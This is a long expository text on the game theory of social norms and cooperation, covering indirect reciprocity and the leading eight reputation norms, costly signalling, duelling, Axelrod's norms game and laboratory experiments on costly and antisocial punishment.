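Without labels, defection has to spread. Each person cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. Suppose four people are paired at random each round. If Ann defects against Bob, both of them defect from then on, and there is a two-thirds chance that in the next round they meet the other two and turn them into defectors as well. Ann gets 5 at first and perhaps 5 again, but before long she gets only 1 in every round. Overall, she gains nothing by defecting first if d is at least about 0.69, compared with 1/2 for two people who always meet each other.

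The threat is weaker in a large community. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so in a village of 1,000 people defection takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone, and Ann can exploit many cooperators in the meantime. Bob must also be willing to pass the defection on. In the four-person case he always is, but in a larger group a patient victim might prefer to keep cooperating to delay the collapse. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that sufficiently patient people can still sustain cooperation, whatever the exact payoffs of the dilemma, and that this cooperation can survive occasional mistakes.

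In the simple version of contagion, one accidental defection or one person who always defects eventually ends all cooperation. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* points out that Kandori's model and other classic ones leave out noise. Contagion is therefore better as a proof that cooperation is possible with very little information than as a description of how villages deal with cheats. Labels are more realistic, but somebody has to observe what people do, judge it and pass on the judgment.

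### Helping strangers to earn a good name

Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others. Theorists usually study it with the donation game, in which a donor can give up c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b. If b = 3 and c = 1, two people who help each other get 2 each, while someone who accepts help without giving any gets 3, so the exchange is a prisoner's dilemma.

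Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's standing, and suppose that everyone helps unless they know that the recipient refuses to help others. Someone who always helps pays c for each benefit received, and so earns b − c for each pair of encounters, one as donor and one as recipient. Someone who never helps pays nothing, but receives the benefit only from donors who do not know, and so earns (1 − q)b. Helping is better when

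b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, helping earns more than refusing only if donors know the recipient's standing more than a third of the time. If they know it half the time, helpers earn 2 and refusers 1.5. If they know it only a fifth of the time, helpers still earn 2 but refusers earn 2.4. Martin Nowak gave the general condition in 2006, which is that the probability of knowing the recipient's standing must be greater than c/b. Hamilton's rule in biology has the same form. An animal benefits its own genes by helping a relative if their relatedness is greater than c/b.

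The condition depends on what uninformed donors do. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021), where reputation and help both vary by degree, incomplete observation mainly slows the community's return to a steady state and does not determine whether cooperation is stable. The condition is also not sufficient. If nobody takes reputation into account, a good reputation brings no benefit, and refusing to help anyone is an equilibrium however well informed people are.

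### Justified refusals

The simplest way to keep track of reputations is to think well of people who helped last time and badly of people who refused. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied this rule, called scoring, in 1998. Its weakness is that donors are supposed to refuse to help cheats, but observers who see only the refusal will think badly of the donor too.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, give a general test for this kind of problem. Let H be the probability that observers think well of a donor who helps, R the probability that they think well of one who refuses, and v the long-term value of a good reputation. Helping pays when

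(H − R)v > c.

A social norm is stable only if donors gain more than they lose by helping wherever the norm requires help, and don't wherever it requires refusal. Under simple rules such as scoring, a good reputation is worth exactly one more act of help. If observers make no mistakes, scoring gives a good reputation to donors who help and a bad one to those who refuse, whoever the recipient is. A self-interested donor will therefore help a cheat, giving up 1 to gain 3. If everyone does this, cheats lose nothing by cheating.

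The problem arises only when people sometimes fail to help by accident. Without such mistakes, a population of people who help only those in good standing contains no one to refuse. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) reports that later theorists found that scoring could not stabilise cooperation when people make such mistakes.

The remedy is for observers to take the recipient into account. If they approve of refusing a cheat and disapprove of helping one, H − R is negative for cheats and the donor has no reason to help them. For recipients in good standing, H − R is still 1 if observers make no errors, and 1 − 2u if they reach the wrong verdict with probability u. With b = 3 and c = 1, the donor still gains by helping these recipients as long as u is below 1/3.

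In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for social norms that work. Their norms had two parts. An action rule determines whether a donor helps, given the standing of both people, and there are 16 such rules. An assessment rule determines the donor's new standing, given what the donor did and the previous standing of both, and there are 256 of these. Of the 4,096 combinations, only eight produced high levels of cooperation and resisted every alternative action rule. Theorists call them the leading eight. Observers who follow them judge donors as follows:

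| What the donor does | Donor was in good standing | Donor was in bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| Helps someone in good standing | Good | Good |
| Refuses someone in good standing | Bad | Bad |
| Helps someone in bad standing | Varies | Varies |
| Refuses someone in bad standing | Good | Varies |

Each of the three cells marked "varies" can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Under Stern Judging, observers approve when a donor refuses to help someone in bad standing and disapprove when the donor helps, whatever the donor's own standing. Under Simple Standing, they approve of either choice. Under all eight norms, people in bad standing can regain good standing by helping someone who has it.

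Glynatsi and colleagues report that people's judgements seem to fit these principles on the whole, but that the evidence is mixed on whether people see refusing to help a cheat as justified. The leading eight depend most on this principle, because without it they would have the same weakness as scoring.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa considered only the donation game. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) compared 1,048,576 combinations of action and assessment rules in prisoner's dilemmas, games of chicken and stag hunts. A cluster of 1,024 stood out as both highly cooperative and highly stable. In each, people in good standing cooperate with each other and defect against those in bad standing. Observers also approve of exactly the conduct that the action rule prescribes, at least when the other player follows the rule, a property Peña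 and colleagues call consistency.

Only two of the leading eight are consistent, Stern Judging and Consistent Standing. Consistent Standing requires people in bad standing to make amends by cooperating with everyone. The two norms differ when two people in bad standing meet. Suppose they are drivers at the crossing described earlier, where each gets 6 if both stop and 0 if both go. Under Stern Judging, both should go. They crash, regain their good standing and get 6 in the next round. A driver who stopped instead would get 2, remain in bad standing and get 2 again before recovering. Stopping therefore yields 4 over the two rounds, compared with 6 for going. But if the driver who gives way got 4 instead of 2, stopping would yield 8, and drivers who stop in this situation could take over the population. As errors become rare, Consistent Standing is the only one of the leading eight that is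 stable in every game of all three kinds.

These findings are stronger evidence against the leading eight as a general theory of morality than as an explanation of cooperation in social dilemmas, because all eight remain stable in every prisoner's dilemma that Peña and colleagues considered.

### When people disagree about who is good

The leading eight assume that everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation. People who rely on their own observations will sometimes disagree, and one disagreement leads to others. Suppose Dan wrongly believes Carla is a cheat and refuses to help her. Observers who think well of Carla will think badly of Dan, and observers will then disagree about anyone who refuses to help Dan.

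This can quickly undermine Stern Judging. Let g be the probability that one person thinks well of another, and suppose that people's opinions are independent. An observer approves of a donor if they agree about the recipient, because the donor then does what the observer thinks right. They agree with probability g² + (1 − g)², which becomes the new value of g. If g starts at 0.99 and observers reassess everyone each round, it falls to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.93 over three rounds and is close to one half after eight. People then have an even chance of a good reputation whatever they do. With b = 3 and c = 1, those who follow the norm earn (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, while those who never help earn 3/2 = 1.5.

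Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all the leading eight norms in simulated populations of 50. Each bystander saw 90% of donors' choices and misperceived 5% of those. Each norm competed with two simple strategies, always helping and never helping, and players tended to imitate whoever earned more. When the benefit of help was five times its cost, four of the norms, including Stern Judging, were used less than 1% of the time. A fifth norm was used half the time, but its followers came to think badly of everyone and helped nobody. The other three persisted with some cooperation, though players typically helped less than 70% of the time.

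Forgiveness helps tit for tat recover from mistakes, but it is of little help here. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021), some observers occasionally approved of conduct that the norm condemns. This made cooperation rarer, because forgiving what others condemn creates a new disagreement. Occasionally helping people in bad standing harmed cooperation less but rarely increased it much.

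### Gossip, public verdicts and longer memories

Gossip can repair reputations by giving people the same opinions. In the calculation for Stern Judging, suppose that the donor and the observer have heard the same gossip about the recipient with probability s, and otherwise judge independently. Without new errors, g settles at 1/(2(1 − s)) when s is below one half, and can stay at 1 when s is higher. Even at s = 1/4, two-thirds of opinions of norm followers are good, compared with one-third of opinions of people who never help. Followers earn 4/3 on average and those who never help earn 1, so cooperation survives, though followers still refuse one another a third of the time. The calculation leaves out lies, but *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (2024) notes that the amount of cooperation depends on how truthful the gossip is.

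An institution can remove disagreement by announcing a single verdict on each person. In the simplest case in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2025), one official judges everyone by Stern Judging and errs with probability u. Cooperation is stable if b/c is greater than 1/(1 − 2u). Agreement matters more than accuracy for this stability. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is stable even if the official is wrong almost a third of the time, whereas with private opinions, approval collapsed from an initial 99%.

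The official needs to be paid. If u = 0.02, each member of the community earns (3 − 1) × 0.98 = 1.96 per round with the institution and nothing without it, so each would be willing to pay a tax of up to 1.96 but would prefer that others paid. Kessinger and Plotkin suppose that the institution audits people at random and gives evaders a bad reputation. Someone who otherwise follows the norm gains nothing by evading if the probability of an audit is greater than the tax as a share of its maximum. A tax of 0.59 is 30% of 1.96, so the institution would have to audit each person more than 30% of the time. Officials might take bribes, so they need auditing too. Kessinger and Plotkin leave the founding of such an institution to political science.

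Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The social leverage effect* that institutions are themselves cooperative enterprises, which depend on people who take part and resist corruption. They propose that a weak concern for reputation can be enough to make people contribute to an institution, which then creates much stronger incentives to cooperate elsewhere. In their account, reputation supports institutions as well as resulting from them.

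Another approach keeps individual judgements but makes them less abrupt. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), observers keep a score for each person, for example from −5 to 5, and classify someone as bad only when the score falls below a threshold. One misperception therefore seldom changes the classification. Four of the leading eight could evolve under these conditions and support high levels of cooperation.

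Newer studies reach similar conclusions. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025) also lets reputations change gradually. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (2025), people respond to a collective reputation when deciding whether to contribute to a public good. All of the leading eight could sustain substantial cooperation in this model when the criteria for a good reputation were moderate. Relaxed criteria kept reputations stable but did not support cooperation when its benefits were low.

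### The standard of judgement

In most of these models, the modellers choose the assessment rule, which sets how observers judge others, and then ask how people will act. Glynatsi and colleagues describe this rule as "externally defined and shared", so nobody can depart from it. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) makes the same criticism and notes that in experiments people judge by different norms.

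The leading eight are therefore stable in the sense that nobody gains by acting differently while everyone judges in the same way. This does not explain why people would judge that way. Observers in the basic models earn nothing by reaching the right verdict, so their own incentives cannot sustain the standard. Hilbe and colleagues come closer to an explanation, because their simulated people adopt an assessment rule together with an action rule. But each simulation offers only one of the leading eight, alongside always helping and never helping, so the eight never compete with each other.

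An assessment rule in these models plays much the same role as normative expectations in Bicchieri's account. People cooperate because they know what others will approve of. Bicchieri and most theorists of indirect reciprocity take that approval as given, but the theorists add a material reason for caring about it.

Several standards of conduct could sustain cooperation, and some differ sharply from ordinary decency. Under one group of the consistent norms that Peña and colleagues identified, people in bad standing must defect against everyone, and observers restore their good standing when they do. The researchers compare this to honour cultures, in which someone who has lost face recovers it by confrontation instead of apology. The comparison is loose because people in the model cannot single out whoever insulted them. These norms are also not stable in every prisoner's dilemma. Still,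 the model suggests that a community could support cooperation with a moral code that outsiders would find perverse.

### Signals of patience

People also judge strangers by acts that help nobody, such as dressing a certain way or saluting a flag. The law professor Eric Posner argued in *Law and Social Norms* (2000) that people use such acts to show that they care about the future and would therefore make reliable partners.

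Retaliation deters only players who are patient enough to care about future losses. In the repeated dilemma with permanent retaliation, cooperation is worthwhile if d, the weight a player gives the next round, is at least 1/2. A player with a d of 0.8 will keep cooperating, while one with a d of 0.3 will cheat at once. Everyone would like a patient partner, but nobody can observe patience directly.

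Suppose a future partnership is worth 10. A patient person who weights it at 0.8 values it at 8 today, and an impatient person who weights it at 0.3 values it at 3. If people accept as partners only those who have given a gift that costs 5, a patient person gains 3 by giving it and an impatient person would lose 2. Only patient people give the gift, so others are right to rely on it. Any cost between 3 and 8 would separate the two types, because both would give a cheaper gift and neither would give a more expensive one.

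The range changes if impatient people intend to cheat. If the partnership is the repeated dilemma, starting next round, it is worth 0.8 × 15 = 12 to a patient person who cooperates throughout and about 0.3 × 5.4 = 1.6 to an impatient person who defects immediately. A gift costing between 1.6 and 12 would therefore separate them. But a gift can be evidence of wealth as much as of patience. If a gift that costs most people 5 feels like a cost of 1 to a rich person, even an impatient rich person will give it.

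Signalling can be wasteful even when it works. Suppose that four people in five are patient, and that a partner gains 4 by accepting a patient person and loses 6 by accepting an impatient one. Without a signal, partners would accept everyone and gain 2 on average. If patient people signal with a gift that costs 5, partners accept only them and gain 3.2 per candidate, an improvement of 1.2. But each patient candidate is 5 worse off and each impatient one, now rejected, is 3 worse off, an average loss of 4.6. Still, no patient person would gain by being the only one to stop giving, because partners would assume that he or she was impatient.

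### Wanting to look good

In Posner's account, a good reputation is valuable because it attracts partners. People may also value the good opinion of others for its own sake. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's 2006 model allows for both reasons. Bicchieri and Sontuoso explain that people in this model weigh the satisfaction of contributing to a public good, the material gain or loss, and what observers will infer about their motives. They want to appear public-spirited and not greedy, but only they know what they are really like.

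A simplified version shows how several equilibria arise. Let v be the satisfaction a person gets from contributing, c the material cost and x the probability that others see what the person does. Let A be the average v that observers expect of someone who contributes, and N the average they expect of someone who does not. A person contributes if

v + x(A − N) ≥ c.

Suppose that v is 0 for 20% of people, 4 for 60% and 6 for the remaining 20%. Contributing costs 8, and everyone's choice is visible, so x = 1. This population has at least two equilibria:

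- Most people contribute. If everyone except the least public-spirited contributes, observers expect a v of 4.5 from contributors and 0 from the rest. Someone in the middle group gets 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 by contributing, which is just worth the cost.
- Few people contribute. If only the most public-spirited contribute, observers expect 6 from contributors and 3 from the rest. Someone in the middle group would get 4 + 3 = 7, which is not worth the cost, but the most public-spirited get 9.

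In the equilibrium with many contributors, failing to contribute suggests that a person does not care at all, while in the one with few, it suggests only that the person is like most others. The stigma therefore differs even though people's tastes and the cost of contributing are the same. If others see less than 8/9 of what people do, the middle group stops contributing and the equilibrium with many contributors disappears.

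Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, found a similar effect of visibility in an experiment. Groups of five people played a video game in which they collected apples that grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a polluted river. Groups succeeded when players could recognise one another and keep track of contributions, and failed when players were anonymous. The players usually solved the problem by taking turns. Artificial agents that learned by trial and error showed the same difference once the researchers rewarded them for keeping a reputation at least as good as their peers'.

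This supports the link between visibility and cooperation, but it does not show that the players wanted to look good. People who can recognise each other can also organise turns and retaliate against free riders. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that concern for reputation must be the explanation. They built that concern into their agents, much as Bénabou and Tirole built it into their utility function.

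Bicchieri and Sontuoso object that image models of this kind do not explicitly include normative expectations and assume that observers regard altruism as good. The same equations would apply if observers admired ferocity or obedience.

### Duels and honour killings

Duelling shows how people can go on sending a signal that many of them dislike. A gentleman in eighteenth-century Europe or America who refused a challenge risked being thought a coward and losing friends, credit and public office as a result. Alexander Hamilton, the American statesman, wrote before his fatal duel with Aaron Burr in 1804 that he disapproved of duelling. He still felt obliged to accept Burr's challenge because he expected his future usefulness in politics to depend on conforming to public prejudice.

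The economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed argued in 2006 that aristocrats used duels as a screening device. On their account, a man who would risk his life for his standing had invested heavily in it and was less likely to betray the patrons who gave him office. This may explain why duelling was once useful to patrons. But a practice can last after it has stopped providing much information. When nearly every gentleman accepts challenges, accepting one reveals very little, though refusing still marks a man as an exception. In the image model, too, stigma is greatest when few people are expected to deserve it.

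If stigma keeps a practice going, reformers can weaken it by giving people another reason to refuse. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made this point in 1995 about laws that barred duellists from public office. A gentleman could decline a challenge because he had a duty to serve, so observers could no longer be sure that he was afraid. In the notation above, such a law raises N, observers' opinion of people who refuse.

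John Thrasher and Toby Handfield applied signalling to feuds, duels and honour killings in *Honor and Violence* (2018). They suggest that a family that murders a relative accused of dishonouring it shows outsiders that it can control its members and will keep its commitments, for example when it arranges marriages. In Bicchieri's coordination matrix for honour killing, families that refuse suffer ridicule and ostracism, and signalling offers a reason why other families would avoid them. Thrasher and Handfield argue that where no state enforces agreements, honour norms can leave everyone better off than they would be without such signals, but that societies can become trapped in these norms after the signals stop being informative.

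The claim that everyone can be better off depends on whom the theorist counts as a player. If the players are families, an honour killing is a loss that a family accepts to secure its alliances. The murdered relative suffers most of that loss, has no say in the choice and does not share in the benefit. Once she counts as a player too, a practice that kills her is not a Pareto improvement on one that would have let her live. Signalling may explain why families continue such killings, which do terrible harm even when the signal is credible.

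### Why this act and not another

Any visible act that requires the right amount of sacrifice could have served the same purpose as the gift in Posner's example. One community might expect an expensive wedding, another a long apprenticeship and a third a scar. Posner treats the choice as largely a matter of history.

Game theorists can narrow the range of costs. An impatient person would never pay 4 for a partnership worth 3, even if the payment were certain to convince everyone. So if someone gives a gift that costs 4 where the usual gift costs 7, observers who reason this through should conclude that the giver is patient. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps developed this test, known as the intuitive criterion, in 1987. If observers apply it, the cost of the usual gift should fall until it is just above 3.

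But the criterion requires observers to notice the less costly act, know roughly what it costs each type of person and assume that whoever performs it is trying to signal something. Hamilton could not have counted on observers to do this if he had answered Burr's challenge with a large donation to charity. Even if observers reason this way, the criterion selects only the cost of the signal. Many acts cost a little more than 3, and a newcomer who wants to be trusted has to know which one the neighbours are watching for.

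## Punishment and the cooperation it already requires

Some ways of punishing a cheat leave the punisher no worse off. A player who answers constant defection with defection is playing a best reply, and a donor who refuses to help a cheat keeps what they would have given. Other punishments can hurt the punisher, as when a villager who confronts a neighbour about overfishing risks a quarrel, or a worker who reports a colleague may lose a friend. But the punisher can aim these punishments at the offender alone, whereas someone who retaliates by no longer contributing to a collective good harms every other member too.

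### What a fine changes

Suppose an outside authority fines anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma. If the fine is f, defecting yields 5 − f against a cooperator and 1 − f against a defector. With f = 3, the game becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | **3**, **3** | **0**, 2 |
| Defect | 2, **0** | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now strictly dominant, so a player does not need to trust the other. If the fine f is below 1, defection remains dominant. If f is between 1 and 2, a player does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, as in the game of chicken. Cooperation is the best reply to both only if f is above 2. If the authority catches only some defectors, the average fine per defection must be above 2, so an authority that catches one in four must charge more than 8.

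### Who pays to impose it

Most social norms have no outside authority to enforce them. In the earlier group of ten, a member who holds back gains 2, and each of the others loses 1. Suppose any member can give up 0.5 to take 1 from someone who has held back. Grose and Paternotte see an advantage in modelling punishment as a separate move like this, because it prompts the modeller to consider what the punisher gives up.

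A member who acts alone must spend 1.5 to impose a fine of 3. If the offender then contributes in the next round, each of the other nine members gains 1, which leaves the punisher 0.5 worse off and the eight who did nothing 1 better off each. If the group never meets again, the punisher loses the full 1.5.

Punishing rule-breakers benefits everyone, but the punisher bears the burden, so each person prefers to leave it to others. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. It is milder if one punishment has a lasting effect. If punishment keeps the offender contributing for two rounds, it is worth 2 to the punisher, who would give up 1.5 for it if nobody else would. But everyone would still rather somebody else did it.

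The members could also fine anyone who fails to punish. But members would lose something by imposing those fines too, so somebody would have to fine the people who failed to impose them. Each level of enforcement seems to need another to support it.

### Axelrod's norms game

Robert Axelrod, who ran the tournaments that tit for tat won, studied this problem in a simulation he published in 1986. He defined a behavior as a norm to the extent that people usually follow it and often punish those they see not following it. Bicchieri's definition instead refers to expectations and does not require punishment.

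His population has 20 agents. In each round, every agent gets one opportunity to defect and knows the probability S that any given agent will see it. S varies at random between 0 and 1. Defecting raises the agent's payoff by 3 and lowers every other agent's by 1. Anyone who sees a defection can punish it, which lowers the defector's payoff by 9 and the punisher's by 2.

Two traits determine what an agent does. Boldness is the highest risk of being seen that the agent will accept, so an agent with a boldness of 3/7 defects whenever S is below 3/7. Vengefulness is the probability that the agent punishes a defection it sees. Each trait has eight possible values from 0 to 1, and the simulation assigns each agent's starting values at random. After every four rounds, agents whose payoffs are at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard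 deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change the copies' traits.

If everyone else is fully vengeful, a defector expects 19 × S punishments and so loses 171S on average. Agents reproduce according to how they compare with others, so the others' losses matter too. The defector gains 3, while each of the others loses 1 from the defection and 2S on average from punishing it. Defecting therefore puts an agent ahead only if 4 > 169S, or S is below about 0.024.

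But vengefulness also lowers an agent's payoff. In a population where everyone always defects, an agent sees about half of the 19 defections by others in each round. Punishing every defection it sees lowers its payoff by 19, while each of the others loses only 4.5 on average, so punishers end up with much lower payoffs than agents who do not punish. Vengefulness then declines, boldness becomes profitable, and the norm collapses.

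Axelrod ran this simulation five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes, but concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had predicted. They also proved that if the traits can take any value between 0 and 1, only a state where everyone is fully bold and nobody punishes can resist a single mutation.

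### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who do not punish. If an agent sees a defection and ignores it, each of the other 18 agents (leaving out the defector) has the same probability S of noticing. An agent who notices can punish the one who ignored the defection, which reduces the punisher's payoff by 2 and the punished agent's by 9. A norm against defection took hold in all five of his runs. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the population starts with favourable enough traits.

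An agent that ignores a defection saves 2 but, if everyone else is fully vengeful, loses an average of 18 × 9 × S = 162S. Agents therefore do better by punishing a defection whenever S is above 1/81, or about 0.012.

However, Axelrod's runs were too short to show the usual long-run outcome. When Galan and Izquierdo repeated them, the norm almost always existed after 100 generations but had usually collapsed in the long run. The metanorm works best when there are defections to punish. Once boldness is very low, agents defect only when they are unlikely to be seen, and anyone who ignores such a defection is unlikely to be seen either. Often nobody defects at all, so all agents get the same payoff however vengeful they are, and vengefulness can drift down by chance. By the time someone defects again, too few agents may be willing to punish.

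Galan and Izquierdo found that whether the norm lasted depended on several details of the model:

- They cut the cost and the size of punishments for not punishing to a tenth, and the norm collapsed quickly. They consider these payoffs more realistic. As Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi had remarked, people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain about it.
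- They reduced the mutation rate to a tenth, which also made the norm collapse sooner. With fewer mutations, the population had more time to drift without any defections to punish.
- They raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, and the norm survived in almost all runs. Agents defected a little more often and in easier view, so those who failed to punish were more likely to suffer for it.
- They changed how agents reproduce. When they repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the one with the higher payoff, the norm soon collapsed.

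In Axelrod's version, an agent can gain at most 3 from defecting in a round but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish. Even these extreme penalties work only because Axelrod also assumes that a single trait, vengefulness, determines both how often an agent punishes defectors and how often it punishes those who do not punish them. Nobody punishes an agent for ignoring a failure to punish, so agents enforce this metanorm only because they cannot punish defectors without also enforcing it. If the two tendencies could vary separately, agents who punished defectors but left the metanorm to others would do better. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could then last. Axelrod therefore ended the regress by assumption, although the assumption may be reasonable for people whose anger at cheats extends to those who tolerate them.

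### Paying to punish in the laboratory

Real people punish even when they have no material reason to. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the group received 1.6 in total. Each member would end up with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

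The 112 subjects played ten periods with punishment and ten without, in varying order. When punishment was available, they saw what each group member had contributed and could assign up to ten points to each of the other members. Each point took away 10% of the recipient's earnings for that period. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some groups stayed together for all ten periods, while others had new members in almost every period. Nobody could identify individuals from one period to the next. Selfish players who reasoned perfectly would never punish and so would never contribute.

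| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, final period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of subjects contributed everything in the final period with punishment, while 53% of the same subjects contributed nothing in the final period without it. Contributions rose as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment, which suggests that people expected others to use it. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to lose about two-thirds of that period's earnings. Groups at first earned less with punishment than without it, but by the final period they earned more.

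Subjects in the changing groups had almost no chance of benefiting later from the people they punished. Elster (2005) points out that in a later version of the experiment nobody met the same person twice, so nobody could gain from a reputation for punishing. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. They compare it to fights during the American petrol shortage of 1979, between drivers and queue-jumpers they were unlikely ever to queue with again.

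The results are awkward for Binmore, who expects unselfish behaviour in the laboratory to fade with practice. Contributions fell without punishment but held steady or rose with it. He could answer that selfish people were learning to avoid fines and that ten periods are too few for the punishers to learn to stop. But the punishers would still have to be following a habit or preference they brought with them. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's theory, even a minority who care enough about fairness to punish can make full cooperation an equilibrium when everyone else is selfish.

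### When people punish cooperators

Fehr and Gächter's subjects mostly punished people who contributed less than the others. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran collective-good experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world and found that some groups punished high contributors as much as low ones. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* reports that a substantial proportion of students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves. Students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to benefit from contributing.

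Begley reports in *Human nature the world over not so fast* that the most cooperative participants contributed 90% of their stake on average and the least cooperative 29%. In some places, participants punished cooperators so heavily that it cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment.

One motive for punishing cooperators seems to be revenge, because people who have been fined may suspect that high contributors imposed the fine. Others may resent cooperators for making them look mean. Herrmann and colleagues found more of this punishment in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. They concluded that opportunities to punish benefit a group only if it also has strong norms of cooperation. The correlation fits this conclusion but does not establish which came first, since effective punishment might also strengthen civic norms over time.

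Willingness to punish is widespread. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports that people in all 15 diverse populations it covers would pay to punish unequal behaviour, and did so more as the inequality grew. The populations differed in whom people punished and varied greatly in how much, and those that punished more also tended to be more altruistic.

### Punishment can support almost any rule

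Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that a group can enforce harmful rules the same way it enforces useful ones. They modelled people who follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it and punish anyone who fails to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, this "moralistic" behaviour can be stable, whatever the rule requires.

Suppose that in the group of ten, the nine other members each pay 0.5 to take 1 from each offender, who loses 9. Failing to impose a fine is also an offence, which the others punish in the next round. A member who holds back a contribution gains 2 but loses 9, so nobody holds back. A member who refuses to impose a fine saves 0.5 but loses 9 a round later, so nobody gains by refusing if d, the weight a person gives to the next round, is at least 1/18. The same comparison applies to anyone who has to punish a refusal.

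The same punishment can sustain a rule that requires people to burn 3 units of their own wealth instead of contributing to the collective good. Obeying costs 3 and disobeying costs 9, so everyone obeys and ends up poorer. The value of the collective good affects how much people gain from a rule, but a rule that produces nothing of value can last just as long. Nobody has to pay a fine while everyone complies, so the group has no enforcement costs that would give it a reason to reconsider.

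Klaus Abbink and colleagues found something similar in a 2017 experiment. They changed the collective-good game so that contributing left both the contributor and the group worse off. This would happen if, for example, each token returned only 0.2 to each of four members, or 0.8 in total. Yet people contributed more when they could punish one another, and their groups earned less as a result. In a second experiment, most subjects judged it socially inappropriate not to contribute, whether or not punishment was possible. They seem to have applied a norm from situations where contributing helps to one where it did harm.

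### The prior-norm argument

These findings suggest that punishment depends on some of the cooperation it is supposed to explain. The argument has four premises:

1. A sanction sustains cooperation only if people expect others to impose it on those who free-ride.
2. Imposing a sanction costs the punisher and benefits the group, so people who care only about their own payoffs will leave it to others unless they have some further incentive.
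3. If that incentive is another sanction, somebody has to impose that one too, and the same problem arises.
4. Unless people agree on what deserves punishment, they may punish cooperators or enforce a rule that harms them all.

On one view, sanctions sustain cooperation only among people who already cooperate in sanctioning and agree on what deserves punishment. A norm of cooperation backed by punishment would then depend on an earlier norm about punishing.

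In laboratory experiments, many people punish others at their own expense, which is evidence that the second premise is not true of everyone. This weakens the conclusion less than the premise, because those people are already disposed to enforce cooperation. An opponent of the argument therefore has to explain either how people could sustain sanctions without that disposition or how the disposition itself could last.

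### Replies that remove the regress

One answer is that punishing can be a best reply in a repeated game. In Boyd and Richerson's arrangement, a single rule covers the original offence and every failure to punish, so an endless list of separate norms is unnecessary. Kandori's labels work similarly and even reward the punisher. In a 1989 model by David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen, selfish players who can ostracise defectors cooperate in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma except the last, and ostracising is part of the equilibrium.

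Such strategies remove the regress, so the third premise fails as a general claim. But they do not make punishing worthwhile when nobody else punishes. If the other nine group members withhold their contributions and do not punish, a lone punisher loses 4.5 every round and takes only 1 from each of them, too little to change what they do. So an equilibrium with no punishment exists alongside the one in which everybody punishes, as we would expect from the folk theorem.

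People can lower this barrier by coordinating before they punish. In 2010, Boyd, Gintis and Samuel Bowles modelled groups whose members first signal that they are willing to punish, then act only if enough others are willing too. Suppose three members are willing, and a fine of 3 makes an offender contribute in the next round. Each gives up 0.5 to punish and gains 1 in the next round, which is worthwhile if d is above 1/2. If one of them dropped out, the fine would fall to 2, which only cancels the offender's gain from not contributing. Each of the three therefore has a reason to take part, even though the other members do not help punish. If only one or two people are willing, they do not act, so they lose very little.

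Here some people still free-ride on others' punishment, but this second-order problem no longer prevents punishment. Boyd and colleagues found that punishers could spread even when initially rare. This is a stronger reply to the problem than showing that universal punishment is an equilibrium, because fewer people need to start punishing together. Those few must still understand one another's signals and agree on who has offended.

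A group can also pay for enforcement in advance. In another 2010 model, Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared punishment by individuals with punishment from a common fund. When everyone contributes to the collective good, nobody can tell who would have been willing to punish a free rider. With a fund, anyone can see who has paid, so the fund can fine those who have not. This removes the regress much as Boyd and Richerson's rule does, but it costs more because members must pay even when nobody commits an offence. Sigmund and colleagues found that funds were more stable than individual punishment but less efficient.

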